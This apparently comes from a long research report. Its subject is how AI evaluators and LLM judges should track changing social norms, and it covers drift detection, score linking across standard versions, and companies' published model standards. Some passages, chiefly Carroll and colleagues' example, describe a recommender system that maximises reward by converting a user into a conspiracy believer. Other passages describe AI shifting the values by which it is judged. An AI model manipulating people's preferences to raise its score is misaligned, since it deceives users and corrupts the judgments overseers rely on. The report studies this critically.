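The optimised prompt had probably become too specialised to the earlier cases, although the experiment doesn't prove it. All 12 combinations of judge and method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt after the change. By the end, all 12 beat the original prompt, but most had not regained their earlier lead.

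The researchers also tried updating whenever the recent average error exceeded a limit. With a limit of 0.4 over the last 20 turns, the rubric method's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A second method's error fell from 0.59 to 0.49. For the rubric method, a slower trigger, with a limit of 0.6 over 50 turns, did slightly worse than the fixed schedule.

The fast trigger's success may come from the number of updates as much as their timing. Its overall error stayed above 0.4, so it must often have been ready to fire again as soon as it had 20 new ratings, while the schedule allowed only six updates. More computing didn't always improve results. With Gemma 4 as the judge, one method used 26.3 million tokens (short pieces of text) but did no better than a version that used 18.7 million.

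Every turn in the experiment came with an immediate human rating, which a working team would rarely have. The experiment also changed the mix of cases but not people's standards. If standards had changed, the software would have treated mismatches with the new ratings as evaluator errors and adjusted the prompt to match the ratings. The evaluator would then have begun applying a new norm without anyone deciding that it should. A team that automates updates therefore needs a person to compare the old and new rubrics before the new one goes live.

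### Weighting recent judgments

Recency weighting keeps old labels but makes them count for less. A simple version gives a label that is *a* years old the weight

w = 2<sup>−a/h</sup>

where *h* is the half-life, the time it takes a label to lose half its influence. With a half-life of two years, a four-year-old label counts a quarter as much as a new one.

Suppose a team has collected 100 labels a year for ten years on one kind of joke, and the share of people who object to it has risen by two percentage points a year. The table shows how far the weighted average falls behind current opinion, and the standard error from the limited number of labels.

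| Weighting | Average age of the evidence | Lag | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life of one year | 1.0 years | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Half-life of two years | 2.1 years | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| All labels equal | 4.5 years | 9.0 points | 1.6 points |

A short half-life reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier. It also gives more influence to temporary reactions and to any recent change in the rater pool. Dropping old labels altogether is the extreme case, and it mostly helped in Florio's study of Italian tweets.

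A single half-life won't suit every item. Opinion on extramarital affairs has hardly moved in 20 years, so discarding old labels about them wastes good evidence. Some slurs that are now rare appear mostly in old posts, and a classifier that gives those posts little weight may fail to recognise them. A team can avoid both problems by weighting labels by age only where relabelling has shown that opinion moved.

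### A two-panel check

Before choosing any of these methods, a team needs to know whether the judge has changed, people have changed, or both. To find out, it can have the current judge rescore a frozen anchor set, as in Li's *Who Drifted*, and have a new panel of people relabel the same items under the original instructions. This combination is an inference from the two methods, not an established protocol.

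| Judge's scores on the anchors | Fresh human labels | What has happened | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | Nothing has changed | Keep the evaluator. If a system's score has moved, look at the system or at new language |
| Different | Same | The judge has changed | Restore the old judge, or recalibrate the new one. Leave the standard alone |
| Same | Different | The norm has changed | Decide whether the standard should follow. If so, release a new version with an overlap period |
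| Different | Different | Both have changed | Restore the old judge first, then make a separate decision about the norm |

The last outcome is the easiest to misread. Suppose people have become more tolerant of swearing, and a provider's update has made the judge more tolerant too. The judge will agree well with the fresh panel, so an ordinary accuracy check won't detect a problem. But the judge's standard changed by accident, and the next update could move it away from people's views.

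Scores should count as different only if they differ by more than the usual noise. The team can measure the judge's noise by having it score the anchors several times on the same day. For human ratings, the team needs a matched panel and a retest group. It should also compare groups of similar anchors, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the overall average.

A team can afford to rescore every week but not to collect fresh labels that often, since having 20 raters label each of 200 anchors means 4,000 labels. A yearly panel may be enough for most subjects. The anchors contain no words coined after the team chose them, so the panel should also label some recent texts.

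### Linking old and new scores

A new standard can lower a system's score even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose an evaluator passes 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 saved answers, for a score of 80. If the team then adopts a stricter standard on demeaning jokes and rescores the same answers, some that passed before may fail, which would lower the score.

| | Pass under the new standard | Fail under the new standard |
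| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass under the old standard | 700 | 100 |
| Fail under the old standard | 20 | 180 |

The new score is 72, down from 80. Since the answers are identical, the whole drop comes from the evaluator. If the next version of the chatbot scores 75 under the new standard, someone who compares that with 80 will think the chatbot has got worse. The 75 should be compared with 72, which shows a three-point improvement.

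The team can prevent this mistake by running both versions of the evaluator on the same outputs for an overlap period and publishing both scores. The period should be long enough to include every system that people still want to compare. Graphs should show each version's scores as a separate line, because a single line would make the change of standard look like a change in behaviour.

It's tempting to subtract eight points from every old score instead. But suppose a second chatbot rarely makes demeaning jokes.

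| | Old standard | New standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First chatbot | 80 | 72 |
| Second chatbot | 78 | 75 |

Subtracting eight would give the second chatbot 70, five points too low. The two systems have also swapped places, so no formula that preserves the order of scores can convert the old results into the new ones. Such a formula also fails when individual items change order, as they did with the replaced judges that Zhang and Yang tested. When the order changes, the team has to rescore the saved outputs with the new version, or start a new series and say that earlier scores aren't comparable.

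Converting scores between evaluator versions is reasonable only if the new version is stricter or more lenient but still ranks systems in the same order, apart from the small changes that repeated runs would produce. Scores from two systems aren't enough to check this, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The team should fit the conversion formula on some systems and test it on others.

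Keeping scores comparable depends on being able to run the old evaluator and having the outputs it scored. For an AI judge, this means saving the exact model, prompt, policy, threshold and settings. This is easier with a model the team can store than with one hosted by a provider.

Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" that lists the model version, the audit date, the number of repeated runs and how the team extracts verdicts from the judge's replies. The card also reports how the judge's verdicts change when a policy is reworded or relaxed. A value evaluator's card could sensibly add the date of the human labels, who the raters were and the reason for each change. *PReMISE* (2026) argues that changing the rubric changes what a fixed judge measures. Even an edit that only tidies the wording needs a new version number, because rewording alone changed up to 9% of verdicts in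 Weng's tests.

### How often to update

An evaluator needs updates to keep up with social norms, but updating it too often can make it follow sampling noise. Acceptance of the death penalty in the United States has fallen by about one percentage point a year since its peak. If a team surveys a new panel of 400 people each year, the difference between two panels has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A yearly update would therefore reflect mostly chance, and the real trend would take about seven years to become clear. A seven-point drop in a single year, like the one in acceptance of gay relations, would be just large enough to detect that year.

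Frequent updates also make comparisons across long periods less certain. In the two-standards example, the eight-point difference has a margin of error of about two points either way. If the team linked each version only to the next, the combined margin would be about three points after two such updates and about 6.6 after ten. If the first version still works, the team can run it and the latest version on the same outputs, which brings the margin back to about two.

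It therefore makes sense to run the two-panel check often, perhaps every year, but revise the standard only when a shift is larger than the noise and appears again in the next round. Waiting for the second round delays the revision by a year, but it filters out reactions that fade within months. PromptOps offers some support for updating in response to evidence instead of on a fixed schedule, though its results concern a change in the mix of cases rather than in social norms.

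New vocabulary requires faster updates. The German newspaper's classifier lost accuracy within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. Adding a new insult to a policy prompt doesn't have to change the norm behind it. Enforcement rules may also have to change quickly for other reasons. OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so the number of violations it records in the first month may not be comparable with the number in the sixth.

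A team in that position could run two evaluators. The first would decide what to block, and the team could update it as often as necessary. The second would score a sample of the same outputs under a standard that stayed fixed between announced revisions. It would cost little to run on only a sample, and it would show whether a fall in violations came from better behaviour or a looser rule.

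## Whether an evaluator should follow social change

A new panel of raters can show that people's views have changed, but not whether an evaluator should change with them. Suppose a joke about a religious minority offended 70% of people in 2020 and offends 40% today. An evaluator that still flags the joke no longer matches majority opinion, but flagging it may still be right.

People disagree about whether an evaluator should follow social change partly because they disagree about what a standard is for. Norms help people live together under the conditions they face, so some researchers want AI systems to keep up as conditions and norms change. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, call for alignment that is "temporally dynamic". Human-rights law exists to protect people even when opinion turns against them, and a standard with that purpose can't depend on opinion. In 1993, a United Nations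 conference of 171 governments in Vienna declared that the universal nature of human rights "is beyond question". In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) would follow some changes and resist others. They want AI systems to distinguish people who have reconsidered what matters from people whose values have drifted under pressure or manipulation.

Many teams choose whether their evaluator will follow social change without ever discussing the choice. An evaluator that nobody updates keeps all its standards fixed, while one retrained each year on the latest labels follows every change. An off-the-shelf LLM judge may neither stay fixed nor follow social change. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' moral priorities drift away from a human baseline as they become more capable. It also questions whether agreement with a human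 baseline, updated to suit each user's politics and culture, is the right goal.

### The cost of falling behind

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, put the case for following into mathematical form. They imagine a person who uses a personal AI assistant in a society whose conditions keep changing. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best under current conditions. At each step, M and V change as follows:

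M → M + λ(V − M)

V → V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture of the person at a learning rate λ. The person learns from experience and moves towards E at a rate w. But the assistant's advice suits the person's past values, so it pulls the person back towards M with strength α, which the paper calls alignment strength. The full model adds the influence of friends and random exploration.

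Suppose E moves steadily by a distance v at each step. V and M eventually move at the same speed as E and stay a fixed distance behind it:

person's lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

assistant's lag = v(α + λ + w) / (λw)

The paper's default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap with the person at each step, so it must trail the person by 0.02 to move 0.002 a step. It also pulls the person back by a tenth of that gap, or 0.002 a step. The person has to make up 0.004 a step, half for the moving environment and half for the assistant's pull. With a learning rate of 0.05, the person must trail E by 0.08 to do this, which puts the assistant 0.10 behind E.

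Without the assistant's pull, the person would be 0.04 behind, so the assistant has doubled the lag from 20 steps to 40. These figures are for a steady trend. In the default simulation, E moves in a random direction at each step, so many steps cancel out and the lags would be smaller.

The person has little reason to notice the problem. In the model, people rely on an assistant if it matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit current conditions. If the gap between the person's values and the assistant's were 0.02, the person would use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

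Sudden changes do more damage. In the simulations, recovery took much longer when the assistant pulled hard towards an old picture of the person (α above 0.25 and λ below 0.1). After an extreme shock, a population with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted, the value lock-in the paper warns about.

The slowdown can also spread from people to institutions. In one version of the model, laws and customs move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, and the speed of social change becomes

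v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, society changes more slowly than it would under outside conditions alone. It changes half as fast when assistants exert no pull, and a third as fast with the default settings.

Making the assistant learn faster, by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5, cuts the person's lag from 0.08 to 0.048. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever the person falls behind E. But that requires knowing where E is, and they admit that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

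### What the model takes for granted

The model can't show that any change is an improvement, because it defines E as the right target. A person's welfare falls with distance from E, wherever E moves. If society began to persecute a minority, people who stayed tolerant would be poorly adapted under the model's definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the erosion of human-rights protections as an example. They note that an attachment to older values could protect people in such a case.

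The finding that any pull from the assistant is harmful also follows partly from the model's assumption that the assistant learns only from its user. Under steady change, such an assistant always trails its user and can only hold them back. An assistant that also learned from the rest of society might help its user catch up.

Unlike personal assistants, evaluators influence people only indirectly, through the posts they remove and the AI systems they help to shape. The nearest equivalent to an evaluator is an extension in which the developer gives every assistant a fixed set of values, C. Suppose the assistant's picture moves towards C as fast as it moves towards the user's values. If E stays fixed and the other settings are at their defaults, the user ends up exactly halfway between E and C. A lag caused by the user's own past would disappear once society stopped changing, but the pull of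 C would remain. Whether that pull does harm depends on whether C or E is the better standard, which the equations don't determine.

### When the majority turns or only seems to

Following public opinion is most dangerous for small groups, because an average gives their views little weight. Suppose a panel of 100 raters includes five members of a minority and labels an insult aimed at that minority. All five find it hateful, and so do 57 of the other 95, so the majority label is "hateful" by 62 to 38. Ten years later, only 43 of the other 95 still find it hateful. The label changes to "acceptable" by 52 to 48, although all five minority raters still find the insult hateful.

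This kind of reversal is realistic, as the recent fall in Americans' acceptance of gay relations shows. A team could give more weight to the views of the targeted group, but it would then be applying a principle about whose objections matter most rather than simply following public opinion.

Apparent changes of opinion can also be fake. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million, and one college student opposed to repeal had produced 7.7 million. An evaluator that learns from upvotes, user complaints or open online surveys can be flooded in the same way, though a randomly drawn panel is much harder to flood.

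Even real participants may give answers that reveal little about their values. Edelman and colleagues point out that people who contribute to lists of principles for AI often submit slogans, such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values". A slogan may express a considered view about safety or child welfare, or it may just show which political side someone is on. If developers copy such statements into an evaluator's policy, political groups have a reason to lobby over the wording.

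A good sample can't filter out the effect of a campaign that really persuades people. Even if the campaign spread lies, people's opinions have changed, and a survey would record the change accurately. To object to following such a change, a team has to object to how it came about.

### When AI changes the judgments it is scored against

AI systems can change people's views too. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second result shows that AI influence can be welcome.

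Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values by which people later judge it. One of his examples is that regular contact with AI may make people more willing to let it act independently. Suppose human raters for a benchmark judge whether an AI agent may spend a user's money without checking first. If people get used to such agents, new raters will object less often, and the agents' scores will rise even if their behavior stays the same.

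Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how training can encourage a system to change what people want. In their example, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. Each recommendation is scored by Bob's values at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because the converted Bob enjoys it. After three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total will convert Bob, even if it has no intention to manipulate him.

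Scoring the system by Bob's original values would prevent this if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believed them when the developers recorded his values, the same rule would reward the system for keeping him a believer. Retraining might not help, because Bob would tell the developers again that he wanted conspiracy theories. A team that relabels its benchmark every year has the same problem if AI has already influenced its raters.

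Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing judgments should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Rule | Judgments that count | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early values |
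| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on AI helping people to improve their values |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring later effects | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Those that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick them |
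| Unambiguous benefit | All those the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer having no AI | May rule out any action at all |

Some of these rules have close equivalents among evaluators. A frozen benchmark uses initial judgments, and one relabeled every year uses something like real-time judgments. The natural-shifts rule would require labels from people whose views AI has not affected, and such people are getting harder to find. People who avoid AI probably also differ from everyone else in age, education and politics.

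Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is best in every case, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this influence as a loop through a whole population. In the model, an AI system learns the opinions of *n* people and passes back a summary. The people treat the summary as independent evidence, although it contains their own views, so they count those views twice. If *a* is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion and *b* is the weight each person gives to the AI's, each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled opinion by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a false belief. With 100 people, this happens even when *a* and *b* are each only slightly above 0.1.

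The condition is harder to meet than it looks for large groups, because people may give less weight to a summary of millions of opinions than to a friend's opinion. The model also assumes that there is a true answer and that people can gather their own evidence about it. If a moral question has no true answer, the loop could still reduce the variety of views.

Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loss of variety in about 838,000 conversations people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5. In all three cases the researchers could test, the trend turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one. A stricter analysis of the most active 1% of users gave results in the same direction on all six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

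Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why variety fell when the versions changed. People can also write about fewer moral topics without changing their minds about any of them. The risk to evaluators is therefore plausible but unproven. The two-panel check could detect a change in people's views, but it couldn't show whether AI had helped to cause it. Randomised experiments could provide better evidence, and Qiu and colleagues suggest one that uses a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for only some users.

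### Predicting moral progress

If following current opinion and freezing an old one are both risky, a developer might try to predict where opinion is heading. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models on each century's text, 18 in all, to stand in for people of the time. They asked each model 5,104 questions about morality and worldview and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

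An AI system then moves through the centuries one at a time and faces three tasks. In the **follow** task, it has to match each century's values as that century arrives. In the **predict** task, it scores higher for matching the values of later centuries. In the **coevolve** task, the system also influences the simulated people, and its score depends on how close those people come to the values of later centuries.

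Qiu and colleagues tried two simple approaches. One realigns the AI system to each century in turn. The other extends past trends and aligns the system to the values those trends predict for one or two centuries later. The table gives results for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

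| Approach | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realign to each century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolate one century | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extrapolate two centuries | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Simple realignment scored higher than extrapolation even on the predict task. With another training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, extrapolating two centuries did better than realignment on the follow and predict tasks, but on the coevolve task extrapolation damaged the AI system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as "far from conclusive".

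The stand-ins for past people are also weak. They are versions of Llama 3, a modern model, with extra training on old books and documents, nearly all in English. The researchers found that they reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. A step of one century is far too long for an evaluator, since opinion can rise and fall again within a few decades.

A more basic problem is that the predict and coevolve tasks count closeness to later values as progress. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but they score systems as if values improve over time. If a later century had become crueller, a system that predicted the cruelty would score well. *ProgressGym* therefore has the same flaw as the DeepMind model, except that it uses later values as the standard instead of present ones.

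Forecasting has had little follow-up. Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later co-led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which investigates whether AI is narrowing people's ideas but doesn't try to predict how their values will change.

### Asking what a change corrects

Edelman and colleagues judge a change by the reasons for it, not by its date or popularity. They use the rejection of slavery as an example. A tally of preferences shows only that people once accepted slavery and later did not, which makes the change look arbitrary. An account that includes people's reasons can show that general principles, such as equal human dignity, support the change.

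Drawing on work by several philosophers, they suggest ways to tell whether a new value improves on an old one:

- **It corrects an error or omission.** Defences of slavery left out the interests of the enslaved.
- **It resolves a conflict.** Honesty and tact sometimes pull in different directions. Respect for the other person covers both and helps to explain when each should come first.
- **It helps a group to cooperate.** A better norm lets people reach good outcomes more reliably.
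- **People can justify it to one another.** The reasons should be coherent and fit the facts.

A team could apply these tests before it changes an evaluator's standard. Americans have become less accepting of medical testing on animals, for example, and supporters of the change can say that the older view gave too little weight to animals' suffering. But if people stop objecting to an insult only because they hear it constantly, it's hard to say what error they have corrected.

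Contested cases are harder because both sides can use the same test. Someone who has come to accept gay relations may say that the old view leaves out how little harm they do. Someone who has turned against them may say that the newer view leaves out religious duty. Both describe their change as correcting an omission, and the test doesn't determine which considerations should count. It can rule out changes that nobody can give a reason for, but when each side has reasons, people still have to judge between them.

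Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Edelman and colleagues describe, leaves that judgment to the public. An AI interviewer asks people how a chatbot should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If they answer with slogans, the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Someone who begins by quoting the Bible may turn out to care that the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another. Their answers form a network, and an algorithm uses it to identify the values that participants consider wisest.

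In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but agreement that a process is fair doesn't make its result right. Judgments of wisdom are also current opinions, and in an earlier century many people might have judged a defender of slavery wise. An AI interviewer could also steer people towards its own view. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question, and describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

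### What could stay fixed

A value evaluator should keep a small set of minimum standards fixed and let the rest change. Keeping every standard fixed would preserve any errors in them. An evaluator written in 1750 would probably have accepted slavery, and today's standards may contain errors just as serious. Manners and the meanings of words can follow current usage. On divisive questions such as the death penalty, an evaluator can report how opinion is split without choosing a side.

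Human-rights treaties are an obvious source for the minimum because many governments have already agreed to them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists some rights that no government may suspend even in an emergency, including freedom from torture and slavery. It allows countries that still have the death penalty to use it for the most serious crimes. A minimum based on the covenant would therefore rule out torture but would not decide whether the death penalty is acceptable.

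A team could use the treaty to label some items and never change those labels in response to a survey. If a new panel were more accepting of torture than an earlier one, the team would publish the finding but keep the label.

Not everyone accepts human rights as a neutral minimum. In 1947, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against a declaration that expressed only Western values, though the association declared its support for human rights in 1999. Eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union, abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. A few months before the Vienna conference in 1993, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that rights are universal but asked for national and regional differences to be taken into account.

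Rights can also conflict over hate speech, which many evaluators cover. The covenant protects free expression, but it also requires governments to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified it in 1992 with a reservation to that requirement, to protect free speech. A hate-speech classifier that treated the ban as a universal minimum would apply a rule that the United States has declined to accept.

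This conflict also weakens the attractive compromise of making protections easy to add and hard to remove. Such a rule would have allowed the abolition of slavery and would block its return. But a new protection against insults restricts what other people may say, so people would disagree about whether it added a protection or removed one.

Even a fixed text can change in meaning. The covenant doesn't mention sexual orientation, but in 1994 the UN committee that interprets it decided that the ban on sex discrimination covers it. The wording had not changed since the United Nations adopted the covenant in 1966, when many countries still treated gay sex as a crime. An evaluator with a fixed minimum would need similar rulings for new cases, so whoever made those rulings could change the standard without changing the text. Großmann makes a similar objection to replacing a fixed list of values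 with a fair procedure, because someone must then decide what counts as fair.

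## Who sets and changes the standard today

The company that owns a chatbot or social network usually writes the standard its evaluators apply. A few outside bodies, including an industry consortium and the European Union, set their own standards or require companies to keep their assessments current. Useful points of comparison are who can start a change, what evidence they need, whom they consult and what they publish.

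### AI companies' own documents

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults that users can override, so a model that normally avoids abuse may insult a user who asks for a roast. OpenAI tests its models against the document using scenarios it released in March 2026, so revising the document changes what counts as a pass.

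Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have written parts of it. OpenAI sets no minimum level of evidence for a proposal, but it lists the usual reasons for an update: public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. Changes in social norms aren't on the list, though they could reach OpenAI as feedback.

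OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026.

| Revision | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Rules for models that act on a user's behalf, a new ranking of whose instructions come first, and some improvements based on public input |
| October 2025 | Guidance on users with delusions or mania, and on emotional reliance on a chatbot |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
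| August 2026 | More on how a chatbot should relate to teenagers, and on false premises and the limits of its abilities |

Most of these changes cover situations that an older standard didn't. For example, few people had considered chatbots that encourage delusions before such chatbots existed, so the October guidance doesn't imply that the public had become less tolerant of them.

Each revision also makes models harder to compare over time. OpenAI charts how well successive models comply with the Model Spec, but it scores older models against rules it wrote after training them. A model from early 2025 might fail a test on emotional reliance that OpenAI never trained it to pass. OpenAI acknowledges this but believes the effect is small and most of the improvement is real. It gave a similar caveat in 2025, when it compared its models with its best one from the previous May. Scoring every model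 against both the old and new rules would show how large the effect is.

A model can also fail because the standard describes behaviour it has not yet been trained for. OpenAI, for example, usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months in the future.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that gives reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text in training, including to rank responses. The text therefore serves as an evaluator's standard as well as a description of Claude's character.

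Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution because Claude had trouble applying the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic expects a model that understands broad principles to handle such situations better than one that follows specific rules. It doesn't seem to have considered whether the public's values had changed since 2023.

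*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks outside reviewers and includes "several Claude models" among its authors. Earlier models thus contributed to the standard for later ones. This is a direct version of the feedback loop that Großmann and others worry about, although human lead authors were in charge of the text. The full constitution is public, and anyone may reuse it. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that the constitution's 84 pages are addressed mainly to Claude. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, partly so that they can tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended.

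Microsoft spent five to six months drafting a Humanist AI Code of Conduct with advice from experts, then published the draft in September 2026 and invited public comments for six weeks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft left open questions such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027.

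The draft's main aim is to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft justified its urgency by pointing to recent hacking by AI agents. Such hacking is good evidence for a rule about shutdown, but it has little bearing on the parts of the code about taste and offence, such as the ban on violent or sexually explicit content.

These documents can also disagree on moral questions. Anthropic describes itself as deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status, while Microsoft's draft states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. If a user asks a chatbot whether it can suffer and it answers that nobody knows, an evaluator based on Anthropic's text would probably pass that answer, while one based on Microsoft's would probably fail it. Neither company has cited public opinion to support its position.

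### Asking the public

AI companies have sometimes asked people outside the industry to help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

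The participants formed two groups with different opinions, but the groups agreed on most statements. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with support in both groups, and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

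As an experiment, Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its product and decided which of the participants' principles to add. It later added one, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

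OpenAI ran its own test of public input in 2025, after pilot studies of about the same size. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to prompts on sensitive topics and explained their choices. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts, with four answers per prompt. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

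A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and they agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement on each pair of the four answers, as its description suggests, random rankings would agree half the time. The model's earlier training had also included data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

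OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a researcher read participants' rankings and reasons and drafted changes. In the second, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method could handle far more answers, but it missed things the researcher noticed, for example that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

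OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, which appeared in the September 2025 revision, and postponed others. They turned down requests to allow erotica for adults and to let models write political messages tailored to particular audiences. A company might reasonably refuse the second kind of request. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, where a single persuasive message may look harmless, but OpenAI also had to consider the effect of someone generating millions of them.

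The participants never saw the proposed rules, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, along with the small sample and the influence of its choice of prompts on the answers. It also acknowledges that the method doesn't capture how principles shift over time. A single round can show where a company's rules differ from people's views, but not whether those views have changed.

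The clearest successor in 2026 is the consultation that Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced. Unlike in the earlier exercises, anyone could respond. An open consultation can reveal problems that the drafters overlooked, but the number of people on each side is a poor measure of public opinion, because those who care most are most likely to write in. OpenAI's note on its August 2026 revision doesn't mention a new round of public input. The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, regular surveys about AI in dozens of countries. Companies could use them to track opinion but don't have to act on the results.

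### Meta's new rules on hateful conduct

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relaxed its rules on attacks against social groups and renamed them from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". The new rules allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, which had previously been banned. Meta cited "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" as the reason. The rules also allowed users to argue that women should be kept out of some military, police and teaching jobs.

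Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the company's old restrictions on speech about immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and described the recent US elections as a cultural tipping point. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

Meta justified a new rule about which statements are acceptable by pointing to the mix of statements in circulation, which is P(x) in the notation for an evaluator's agreement with people. That mix doesn't show how people judge the statements, because a remark can become more common while most people still find it hateful. Election results don't show this either, since someone may vote for a candidate because of prices or taxes.

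Gallup's polls on gay relations don't show how many Americans wanted Meta to remove posts calling gay people mentally ill, because someone can find an insult wrong and still want the platform to leave it up. To measure support for the change, Meta could have shown some affected posts to a random sample of users and asked what should happen to the posts. Meta published no such study. The sample would also have needed users from many countries, because the rules apply worldwide, while the speech Meta cited was mostly American.

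Meta changed its automated enforcement at the same time. Its systems would scan mainly for illegal content and the most serious violations, and would act on lesser ones only after a user complained. The confidence required to remove a post would also rise. Because the rule and its enforcement changed together, later figures are hard to interpret.

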